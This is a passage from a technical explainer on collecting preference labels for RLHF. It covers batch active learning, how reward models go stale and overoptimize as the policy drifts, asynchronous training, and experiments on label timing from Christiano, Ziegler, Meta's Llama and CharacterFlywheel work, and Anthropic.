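Suppose 16 readers have rated the story about compound interest and 16 have rated the formula. The averages are 6.0 and 5.8 out of ten, each with a standard error of 0.5, and 1,000 more readers will come before the next ratings do. UCB1 is deterministic, so without new ratings it shows all 1,000 readers the story. This adds little regret if payoffs are stable, and the queueing method of Joulani and colleagues even repeats questions on purpose. But it is a poor way to find out which explanation is better, because the new ratings are all of the story and reduce the standard error of the difference only from 0.71 to 0.50.

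Thompson sampling spreads the questions across the options by choosing at random. Before each question, the learner draws a plausible average for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. It would show the story to about 61% of the readers and the formula to 39%, matching the probability that each is better. The standard error of the difference would then fall to about 0.13. Vernade and colleagues propose a randomized method of this kind for delayed answers, but they prove their regret bound only for the deterministic method.

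A deterministic learner can also avoid repetition by counting pending questions as already explored, as Vernade et al. and Wang et al. do. A question's features are available before its answer arrives, so the learner can immediately lower the exploration bonus for similar questions. Howson et al. count only questions whose answers have arrived, so their learner repeats itself if the available options stay the same. In preference learning, new prompts add some variety, but a deterministic rule could still compare a story with a formula for every prompt.

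Choosing questions at random is inefficient when delays affect some options more than others. If one option makes up a twentieth of the planned mix and 1,000 answers about it are late, the learner needs about 20,000 more random questions to replace them. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore have the learner ask each planned question a fixed number of times and then repeat only the ones without answers. In a labeling project, this would mean sending the unanswered comparisons to other labelers instead of ordering a new random batch. It would also reduce the bias from hard pairs, as long as the new labelers don't skip them too.

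## Choosing many comparisons at once

A language model can generate thousands of answer pairs for the price of a few human labels, so a developer can create far more comparisons than labelers will ever see and send out only those whose labels should teach the model most. Researchers call this active learning. It is simplest when the developer gets each label before choosing the next comparison. With a labeling batch, the developer has to choose hundreds of comparisons at once, and the ones that look most useful individually are often nearly identical.

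### Why the top-scoring questions repeat one another

A common way to score a question is by mutual information, which measures how much its answer should reveal about the right reward model. The developer needs a collection of plausible reward models instead of just one. If $y$ is the label and $\omega$ stands for the reward model's parameters, the score is

$$I(y;\omega) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(y\mid\omega)\big],$$

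where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty about the label now, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew the right reward model.

The second term matters because some comparisons are ambiguous. Suppose half of the plausible reward models give a story about compound interest a 90% chance of beating a formula, and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, so the label has 1 bit of entropy. Under any one reward model the entropy would be 0.47 bits, so the label provides an expected 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If every reward model predicts 50%, the average is the same, but the label provides no information because labelers would split evenly whichever model is right. A developer who picks pairs only because their average prediction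 is close to 50% may buy many uninformative labels.

Now suppose the developer can send two questions. The candidates include the story question, a near-copy with a few words changed, and a question about whether readers like a worked sum. The developer has no idea whether they do, and the preferred answer would win 80% of the time, so the label for this last question provides only 0.28 bits of information. The story question and its near-copy have the two highest individual scores.

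| Batch | Sum of the two scores | Information from both labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Story question and its near-copy | 1.06 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Story question and worked-sum question | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

The copy adds only 0.21 bits because its answer mostly confirms the other one. A second answer still helps because labels are noisy, but the worked-sum question adds more despite its lower score. The scores of ten copies of the story question would sum to 5.3 bits, although there is only one bit to learn about whether labelers prefer stories.

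### Scoring the batch as a whole

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score all the questions in a batch together:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\omega) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(y_i\mid\omega)\big].$$

The first term is now the entropy of the whole set of labels, which is low if one label largely predicts another. Trying every batch is impossible, since there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose even 10 questions from 1,000. BatchBALD therefore builds the batch greedily, starting with the highest-scoring question and repeatedly adding the one that raises the joint information most. In the example, it would pick the story question and then the worked sum.

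The greedy batch contains at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. This follows from submodularity, the property that a question adds less information to a large batch than to a smaller one contained in it.

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on pictures of handwritten digits with known labels. When they put three slightly different copies of each picture in the pool and chose ten at a time, picking the ten pictures with the highest individual scores was worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still worked well. Without the copies, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, against 250 for the top-ten method. Its batches of ten were almost as good as choosing one picture at a time.

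Labeling batches for language models are too large for the joint entropy to be computed exactly. The exact calculation sums over every combination of answers, and there are 1,024 combinations for ten comparisons but about $10^{38}$ for 128. Kirsch and colleagues randomly sample combinations for all but the smallest batches. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) replaces the calculation with an approximation that takes less computation.

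A reward model that is linear in known features allows a simpler shortcut. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure the uncertainty about a pair with feature difference $\psi$ as

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

where $V$ is the information matrix from experimental design, summed over earlier comparisons, with a small term $\lambda I$ added to keep it invertible. They use this measure to steer the policy toward unfamiliar answers, but it would also suit batches, because it doesn't depend on the labels. After adding a question to the batch, the developer can update the inverse directly:

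$$V^{-1} \leftarrow V^{-1} - \frac{V^{-1}\psi\psi^\top V^{-1}}{1+\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1 and the story question has a $\psi$ of length 1, its uncertainty starts at 1. Once it is in the batch, an identical question has an uncertainty of only 0.71. If a question about an unrelated feature has a $\psi$ of length 0.8, its uncertainty stays at 0.8, so it comes next.

### Spreading the questions out

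Diversity methods avoid the information calculation by picking questions that are individually promising and different from each other. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) compared several of these methods for robots. In each question, a person sees two movements, such as two ways of driving past another car, and picks the better one. The learner uses these choices to estimate the weights people give to features such as speed and distance from other cars.

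The learner scores 500,000 possible pairs individually, shortlists the 200 with the highest scores, and reduces the shortlist to a batch of ten. The simplest rule for this reduction takes the ten highest-scoring pairs. Another groups the shortlist into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each, and a variant does this using only pairs on the outer edge of the shortlist. The last rule, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and drops the less informative one until ten are left.

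In a simulated system with noisy answers, all four batch rules beat random questions, but choosing one question at a time worked best. The three diversity rules did significantly better than the top-ten rule, and successive elimination had the best average of the three. On the five robot tasks, the batch methods needed 3.8 to 5.7 seconds of computing per question, compared with 79 to 189 seconds without batches. For 150 questions in the driving task, batching cut computing time from more than three hours to about 14 minutes. Part of this difference arises because the batch methods chose from a list prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous range of movements. That search may also explain why the one-at-a-time method did poorly on two of the tasks.

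Ten people then answered 150 questions selected by successive elimination. About 70 were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 to learn which basket a person wanted a robot to throw a ball into. Bıyık and Sadigh kept the batch size fixed but suggest starting with smaller batches, because the early answers are the most informative.

In later work, Bıyık and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, used a determinantal point process, which draws whole batches at random but favors varied ones. In the standard form, each question $i$ has a quality $q_i$, each pair of questions has a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the matrix with entries $q_i q_j s_{ij}$. For two questions, the determinant is

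$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s_{12}^2).$$

A batch of two questions, each of quality 1, with a similarity of 0.99 gets a value of 0.02. If the second question instead has a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0 to the first, the value is 0.64, so this batch is 32 times as likely to be chosen.

### Guarantees for greedy batches

Asking questions in batches can require more labels than asking them one at a time, even when a batch contains no repetition. The number of extra labels depends on how strongly one answer affects which question is worth asking next.

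For example, suppose labelers have an ideal length for an explanation, somewhere among 1,024 possible lengths, and always prefer whichever of two neighboring lengths is closer to it. A developer who asks one question at a time can halve the range with each label and find the ideal with 10 labels. With a single batch, the developer has to compare every length with the next, which takes 1,023 labels. With two batches, the developer needs 62 labels, 31 to narrow the range to 32 lengths and 31 more to search those.

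The theory covers problems with a property called adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected benefit of a question never rises as more answers come in. For such problems, *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization* (Chen and Krause, 2013) proves that choosing each batch greedily is competitive with the best batch strategy. In some cases, it is even competitive with the best strategy that asks one question at a time.

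*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) considers a learner that picks $k$ of $n$ possible questions. In order $\log n \cdot \log k$ rounds, the learner can get nearly 63% of the value of the best one-at-a-time strategy, which is as much as greedy selection guarantees with full adaptivity. With fewer than order $\log n$ rounds, no method can guarantee any constant share of that value. If every batch has the same size $r$, the guarantee can worsen by a factor of order $r/\log^2 r$, which is about 21 when $r$ is 1,000.

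Choosing 10,000 comparisons from 100,000 would take about 100 rounds by the first formula, ignoring constants. A bandit with a few fixed options needs only a handful, because the same questions stay useful throughout. Preference learning is probably less demanding than the worst case, since an answer seldom rules out half of the remaining questions. But it may not meet the condition, because a comparison between two kinds of worked sum can become more valuable once a label shows that readers like worked sums.

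### Experiments with language models

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) tested active selection with DPO on two models of about 800 million parameters. One continued movie reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarized Reddit posts. In each round, the current model wrote answer pairs for 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, GPT-4 labeled the 128 highest-scoring pairs, and the researchers retrained the starting model on all labels collected so far.

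They scored each pair by the gap between the current model's implicit rewards for the two answers, and picked the pairs with the *largest* gap. If the model is confident and wrong, the label causes a large correction. A hybrid rule first narrowed the prompts to those where the model was least certain what to write. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

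| Task and number of labels | Random pairs | Largest gap | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On reviews, 512 labels chosen by the hybrid rule gave a slightly better model than 768 random ones, saving about a third of the labels. The first batch of 128 made no clear difference. DPO's implicit rewards measure change from the starting model, so before any training every reward gap is zero. A developer who buys all labels in one batch can't benefit from this rule.

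In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) updated a much smaller model after every 200 labels, using a reward model in place of human labelers. After seven rounds (1,400 labels), their own reward model predicted 59.7% of choices correctly, compared with 56.1% when pairs were chosen at random. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but they came from a single run in which random selection did worse than it had with 1,400 labels. Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also selects informative pairs and uses simulated choices.

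Human labels are rarer in these experiments because each selection rule requires labels for different pairs. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used two existing datasets of human preferences. Their method favors pairs on which the reward model is uncertain for lack of data, as well as varied prompts. It needed 33% to 68% fewer labels. This is the best evidence for combining uncertainty with diversity, although the experiments measured how well a reward model predicts choices, not the quality of a language model trained with it.

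### Confident or close pairs?

Other researchers recommend nearly the opposite of the largest-gap rule. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want the reward model to predict the better answer in every pair, so they ask about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Their greedy method picks the pair with the highest value of

$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated score difference}|.$$

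A pair with an estimated difference of 3 and a margin of 2 gets −1, because its winner is already clear. A pair with a difference of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5 gets 0.3, so it comes first even though its score difference is known more precisely.

This can save many labels. In one of their examples, each of 30 pairs depends on a different feature, and the true score difference is 1 for 29 pairs and 0.1 for the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that uses only the margins needs about 3,000 labels, while theirs needs about 130. But about 100 of those 130 go to the last pair, where the better answer wins only 52.5% of the time. A developer who wants good answers could accept either answer in that pair. Zhao and Jun reply, in effect, that a reward model should rank all answers correctly, not just find the best one.

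Which rule is better probably depends on how reliable the reward model is. Early in training, its confident predictions are often wrong, and Muldrew and colleagues found many such errors among the pairs they selected. Later in training, a label that contradicts a confident prediction is more likely to be the labeler's mistake. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 as the labeler, and its labels were fairly clean, since it repeated its choice more than 90% of the time in a small test. With human labelers, the largest-gap rule might do worse.

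The two rules are also easy to mix up. *CoAct* (2026) includes a baseline named after Muldrew and colleagues' rule but picks the pairs with the smallest gap, so results for "preference certainty" in different papers may not be comparable.

### When random selection does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against active selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four newer models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in 625 steps with batches of 64, using reward models and GPT-5 family models as judges. Their active method, which chose prompts where the model was uncertain and then pairs with the largest gap, had no consistent advantage over random pairs. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection beat active selection with all three models tested, in one case by 85% to 66%.

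Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned most of what they need, so almost any sample of their current answers is informative enough. However, they tested only the largest-gap rule, which did nothing to vary the questions within a batch. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against diversity methods.

Active selection made training more stable in some cases. When the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from a weak reward model, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but by 0.4 points with active selection.

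Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9. This delay is serious when the judges are automatic but minor when they are people. At five minutes per comparison, 64 labels take more than five hours, so the extra three minutes of computing would save time overall if it made even one or two labels unnecessary.

Actively chosen labels may be less useful when the developer moves on to another model, because they concentrate on the gaps one model had at one time, and its successor may have different ones. Neither Muldrew and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues trained a second model on labels selected for the first, so their experiments don't show how large this loss is. Randomly chosen pairs also remain a fair sample of the prompts, which makes their labels suitable for testing. If labelers are evenly split on half of all pairs and prefer one response 95% of the time on the other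 half, a perfect reward model predicts 72.5% of the labels on random pairs correctly, but only 50% of those in a batch selected for evenly split pairs. A developer who plans to reuse the labels could therefore choose part of every batch at random and record which part.

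## Reward models that fall behind the model they score

Even a randomly chosen batch of labels becomes less useful as the policy changes. Developers fit the reward model to answers from the policy they had when they sent out the batch. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, which begins to produce answers unlike any that labelers compared. The reward model scores some of these answers too highly, and they become more common because training reinforces high-scoring answers. New labels can correct the scores, so the damage depends on how much a developer trains the policy between batches of labels.

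### How the errors grow

Suppose labelers like explanations of compound interest best at about 200 words. An explanation loses 1 point if it is 100 words off in either direction, and 4 points if it is 200 words off. The starting model writes between 50 and 150 words. In this range longer is always better, so a reward model that assumes a constant effect per word learns to add about 2 points for every 100 words. The table compares the reward model's scores with the true ones, with the two set equal at 100 words.

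| Length of explanation | True score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | −1 | −1 |
| 150 words | −0.25 | 0 |
| 200 words | 0 | 1 |
| 300 words | −1 | 3 |
| 400 words | −4 | 5 |

Training on these scores improves the explanations at first. Once they pass 200 words, they get worse while their scores keep rising, and at 400 words labelers would prefer the original 100-word version about 95% of the time. Researchers call this overoptimization. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the learned score, but human judgments improve only for a while and then often decline.

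A second batch, on answers of 250 to 350 words, would reveal the mistake because labelers would now prefer the shorter answer in most pairs. The developer needs that batch before training pushes the policy's answers far past 200 words, however many days labeling takes. The KL penalty slows the drift, but it also slows the useful change from 100 to 200 words.

### More labels or newer ones

Buying more labels on the original answers doesn't solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited labels, a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers is generally not the best one for a later policy. The paper assumes that the reward model can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so fitting makes it more accurate for answers like those in the data than for others. In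 the example, a million more labels on answers of 50 to 150 words would only confirm the same slope. A more flexible reward model could learn that the benefit of extra words shrinks, but it would still have no direct evidence about 300-word answers.

Ackermann and colleagues propose using the old labels again with new weights. A pair of answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_1)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a_2)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_1)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_2)},$$

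so a pair counts for more if the new policy is more likely to write it. Ideally, the developer would refit the reward model after every policy update. That takes too much computing, so they refit it at intervals. In experiments on summaries and chatbot answers, this produced better policies than standard RLHF or DPO without any new labels.

The weights become very uneven once the policy has changed a lot. Suppose one answer in ten was a story under the old policy and nine in ten are stories under the new one. A pair of stories then gets a weight of 81, a mixed pair gets 1, and a pair without stories gets about 0.01. Of 10,000 labeled pairs, only about 100 contain two stories, and these carry 81% of the total weight. The whole set is worth about as much as 150 equally weighted labels. Reweighting may therefore keep a round of labels useful somewhat longer, but after a change this large the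 developer needs new labels.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF. They used a small policy with 410 million parameters and replaced human labelers with a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, they collected new preferences on answers to 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round.

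Fitting the reward model to the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. One reason may be that the pooled set was four times as large by the last round. But old labels also contain information that new ones lack. In the length example, the first batch shows that longer is better up to 150 words, and the second shows that shorter is better above 250 words. The reward model needs both batches to learn that the best length is in between.

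Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from the original model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected fresh labels before each new round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it is never trained on answers from the latest model. The 14 weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. They totaled 1,418,091 comparisons, more than half of which arrived in the last four weeks. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions in this period, with an average of nearly three batches for each.

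Labelers also rated how much better the preferred answer was. Over time, the share of pairs they rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share they rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to its models improving, so that labelers more often had to choose between two good answers. Labelers' choices on such pairs are hard to predict. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with labelers on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" or "unsure" pairs.

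A falling average can therefore make a reward model look outdated when only the mix of pairs has changed. Using Meta's accuracy for each of the four ratings, the average would be 66% if each rating made up a quarter of the pairs. The same reward model would average 62% if 10% of the pairs were rated significantly better, 20% better, 30% slightly better and 40% near-ties. Meta also asked labelers to write harder prompts as the project went on, which probably changed the mix further.

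To check for overoptimization, Meta scored its models with a second, more general reward model trained on public datasets. The two sets of scores didn't diverge, and Meta suggested the repeated updates might be why.

But using only recent data caused a different problem. For most of the project, Meta improved the policy by rejection sampling, in which the policy writes many answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and developers fine-tune the policy on those. Up to the third version, Meta took these answers only from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reported considerable improvement, without giving figures. This suggests that answers the current policy would no longer write can still help it keep a skill.

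In each of the six rounds it ran for Llama 3 in 2024, Meta fitted the reward model to all the preference labels collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. Old labels remain useful for the reward model because it has to judge many kinds of answers, and an old label is still a valid judgment about the two answers it compares. They are less useful for DPO, which directly changes the probabilities of the labeled answers, because lowering the probability of a mistake the model has already stopped making does little good.

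Meta used only pairs in which labelers found one answer clearly better. If near-ties became more common as the model improved, as they had with Llama 2, each successive batch yielded a smaller share of usable labels.

### How reward models did on later batches

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well reward models predict labels collected after the models were fitted. It describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each development cycle, Meta collected conversations and labels, fitted new reward models and trained the next version. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta ran week-long tests of new versions on randomly selected users.

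The table shows the share of labelers' choices that each of four reward models predicted correctly in static chats, where labelers judge the last response in a finished conversation. Each model learned from all labels up to the date in its row.

| Reward model | Batch of September 23 | Batch of October 18 | Batch of November 18 | Batch of December 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
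| October 18 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November 18 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December 29 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September reward model had an accuracy of 0.725 on its own batch but only 0.572 on the October batch, collected 25 days later. Since guessing gives 0.5, it lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. In interactive chats, where labelers talk to the character directly, its accuracy fell from 0.608 to 0.503, almost no better than guessing.

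Harder pairs can't explain most of this loss, because reward models trained on a batch always scored above 0.71 on it. New labels did little harm to accuracy on old batches, and the December reward model did slightly better on the September batch than the September reward model had.

However, the policy doesn't seem to have drifted steadily away from its September answers. The September reward model did about as well in December as in October, whereas steady drift should have made it do worse on each new batch. The November reward model lost less accuracy over 41 days than the September one did over 25. The October labels didn't help with the November batch, on which the September and October models scored 0.558 and 0.557. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences.

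Many things besides the policy changed between batches. Meta revised the questions it asked labelers in response to user feedback and model failures. It also taught the model to generate images, first on request and later unprompted, so labelers had new behavior to judge. Users' conversations changed too, and the labelers themselves may have changed. Some answers came from a pool of models or from instructions to rewrite a response, so a new batch didn't contain only the newest policy's answers. Meta kept its guidelines largely the same, however, so a change in the labeling standard is a less likely cause than a change in the tasks.

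Developers need to know why a reward model has become less accurate before they change a schedule. They could find out by asking the same labelers, in the same week, to compare the old and new policies' answers to the same prompts. If the old reward model is accurate for the old answers but not for the new ones, the policy has moved too far, and shorter rounds or less training per round should help. If it is inaccurate for both, the tasks, the users or the labelers have changed. New labels would still help in that case, but training the policy more slowly wouldn't.

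### Recent prompts and the failure of version 12

In one of Meta's experiments, Nie and colleagues isolated the effect of prompt age by training the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from the latest version's conversations and once on prompts from earlier versions'. With recent prompts, engagement depth (the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all) was 10.6% higher, and engagement breadth (how regularly users engaged during the test) was 1.6% higher.

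Prompts can go stale because they contain the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier responses, which it tends to imitate. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the emojis in the conversation history. Prompts from an old version of the model may therefore train the new version to continue conversations containing responses it wouldn't have written. The comparison is good evidence for using recent prompts, but it measured engagement and didn't vary the age of the preference labels.

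Version 12 was the project's clearest case of overoptimization. Before each release, Meta calculated how often its reward models scored the new version's response above the old version's. On prompts from user traffic, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%, but for version 12 it reached 70.7%. On internal traffic it was only 43.7%. In the test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%, so the reward models had been useful only one release earlier. Emoji use had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12, and Meta reduced it with new guidelines and a different mix of data.

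Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. They also keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at about 60%. Engagement rose again in the three versions released under these rules. The exact limit is uncertain because it rests mainly on one failure among eight releases.

With such a limit, progress depends on the number of rounds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if each version beats the previous one 60% of the time, the third version beats the first 69% of the time. Two cautious rounds therefore gain nearly as much as version 12 appeared to gain in one, but they let the developer collect labels on the intermediate version and correct the reward model before continuing. A developer whose labels take months might accept a higher limit to save a round, at a greater risk of a failed release.

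### How stale the answers can be

Staleness can also affect policy training even when the scores are reliable. Many developers save time by generating answers on some computers while training the policy on others, so the policy trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself. Experiments with this method, called asynchronous training, show how much lag the training algorithm can tolerate.

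In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a fixed reward model to train models to summarize Reddit posts. The policy generated enough summaries at a time for between 1 and 64 updates. With 64, it generated new summaries only four times in the whole run, about 33,000 each time, as many as in a sizable labeling batch. They scored the results with a larger reward model.

Using answers for two updates was almost as good as using them for one. Beyond that, the win rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates. With PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, staleness mainly slowed training. The policy still reached about the same win rate for a given distance from the starting model.

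Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to newly written pairs, tolerated staleness best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at a lag of 64 updates. Larger policies also tolerated staleness better, and with 2.8 billion parameters even the stalest setting came close to the best result. Larger reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't help with stale answers. With a short lag, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster without loss of quality.

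More recent experiments mostly use mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer. Many use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that allowing a larger lag slowed early learning. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost accuracy when answers were 16 updates old and collapsed at 32. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a corrected method reached 53.7% accuracy at a lag of 16, compared with 53.8% when trained on current answers.

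Methods like these have to deal with the same uneven weights as reweighted preference labels. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when answers are stale, a few heavily weighted ones dominate each update. Their method makes the update smaller, by lowering the learning rate, whenever the weighted answers are equivalent to only a few equally weighted ones. Training then remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old answers did at least as well as GRPO on competition mathematics and programming.

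Ordinary PPO can also work with a small lag because it limits how far each update can move the policy. But *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that when the answers are very stale, this limit can keep the policy close to an older, worse version of itself.

The number of updates is still a poor measure of how much lag is safe. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the answer-writing model's parameters. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to this interval. A developer who doubles the interval therefore has to roughly halve the learning rate, which keeps the policy's movement between refreshes about the same.

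A low learning rate can also hide instability by delaying a collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before it happened. Song and colleagues warn that a long period of rising rewards doesn't prove that training is stable. A developer who tests a new labeling schedule on a short run could therefore miss a later collapse.

None of these experiments shows that old preference labels are safe to use for 16 or 128 updates. A program that checks a mathematical result is just as reliable for a new kind of answer as for an old one, and Noukhovitch and colleagues kept their reward model fixed. The corrections account for answers coming from an older policy, but they don't change the scores. If the reward model overrates 400-word explanations, a policy trained with perfectly corrected updates will still learn to write them, and the developer can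 learn that they are too long only from labels on such explanations.

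## Experiments that varied how often labels reach the model

Since 2017, researchers have tested whether labels help more when they arrive throughout training than when they all arrive at the start. A fair test uses the same number of labels in both cases and changes only the timing. Few experiments do exactly this, and fewer still use human labelers.

### Early tests with games and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had labelers watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and pick the better clip. Labeling continued while the policy trained, so new labels kept correcting the reward model.

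For comparison, they trained versions that received all their labels at the beginning. Both versions received 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per game from a program that knew the true score. The versions with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, a table tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept the same rally going endlessly. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained little evidence that scoring is good.

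In the continuous version, Christiano and colleagues made the labeling rate fall in inverse proportion to the training time so far, so about as many labels arrived between steps one and two million as between two and four million. This gave the policy a usable reward model early and still left some labels for its later behavior. Human contractors followed the schedule only roughly. In the games, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest uneven labeling as one possible reason the human labels were less effective, along with contractors' mistakes and disagreements.

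Ziegler and colleagues made the same comparison for language models in 2019, with human labelers. Their online version also collected labels faster at first. If $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start and $N$ the final number, then before training on answer $n$ of two million, the developer needed

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N-N_0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

labels. Training paused whenever labeling fell behind, and at least 1,000 questions were always open. Halfway through training, three-quarters of the later labels had to be in.

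Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times, with the same number of new labels between retrainings. If these retrainings divided the later labels into 20 equal parts, the first came after about 51,000 answers, and the last reward model scored the final 447,000. The offline version used the same number of labels, all on answers from the starting model.

| Task | Labels for each version | Share of texts on which labelers preferred the online version |
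|---|---|---|
| Continue a story in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarize Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarize news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts instead of 64%. Each figure in the table comes from 1,024 texts and three labelers per text, so the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. Differences between training runs are a larger source of error. On Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so chance in a single run can probably shift such a result by ten points or more.

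The online model scored three points higher on news articles in ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with one written by a person, but Ziegler and colleagues similarly warn that this gap may be largely noise. The human preferences are better evidence because they favor online collection by similar margins on both datasets. The offline model also often wrote inaccurate summaries, while the online model avoided most errors by copying whole sentences.

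The style tasks apparently ended in ties because the reward model could learn what a positive or vivid sentence looks like from the starting model's answers. The model had to add only about a sentence, and 5,000 labels worked as well as 20,000.

Although online labeling produced better summaries, Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect labels in batches in future. Their online system was hard to build and debug, because a bug in labeling, reward modeling or policy training stopped all three, and fast labeling made quality control harder. They planned to collect a batch of labels, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then collect the next batch on the new policy's outputs.

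### Weekly updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Anthropic that updated its models about once a week. Crowdworkers talked to a model with 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at every turn. Anthropic added the new labels to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the crowdworkers the new policies to talk to. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so Anthropic kept several versions in use at once to preserve some variety.

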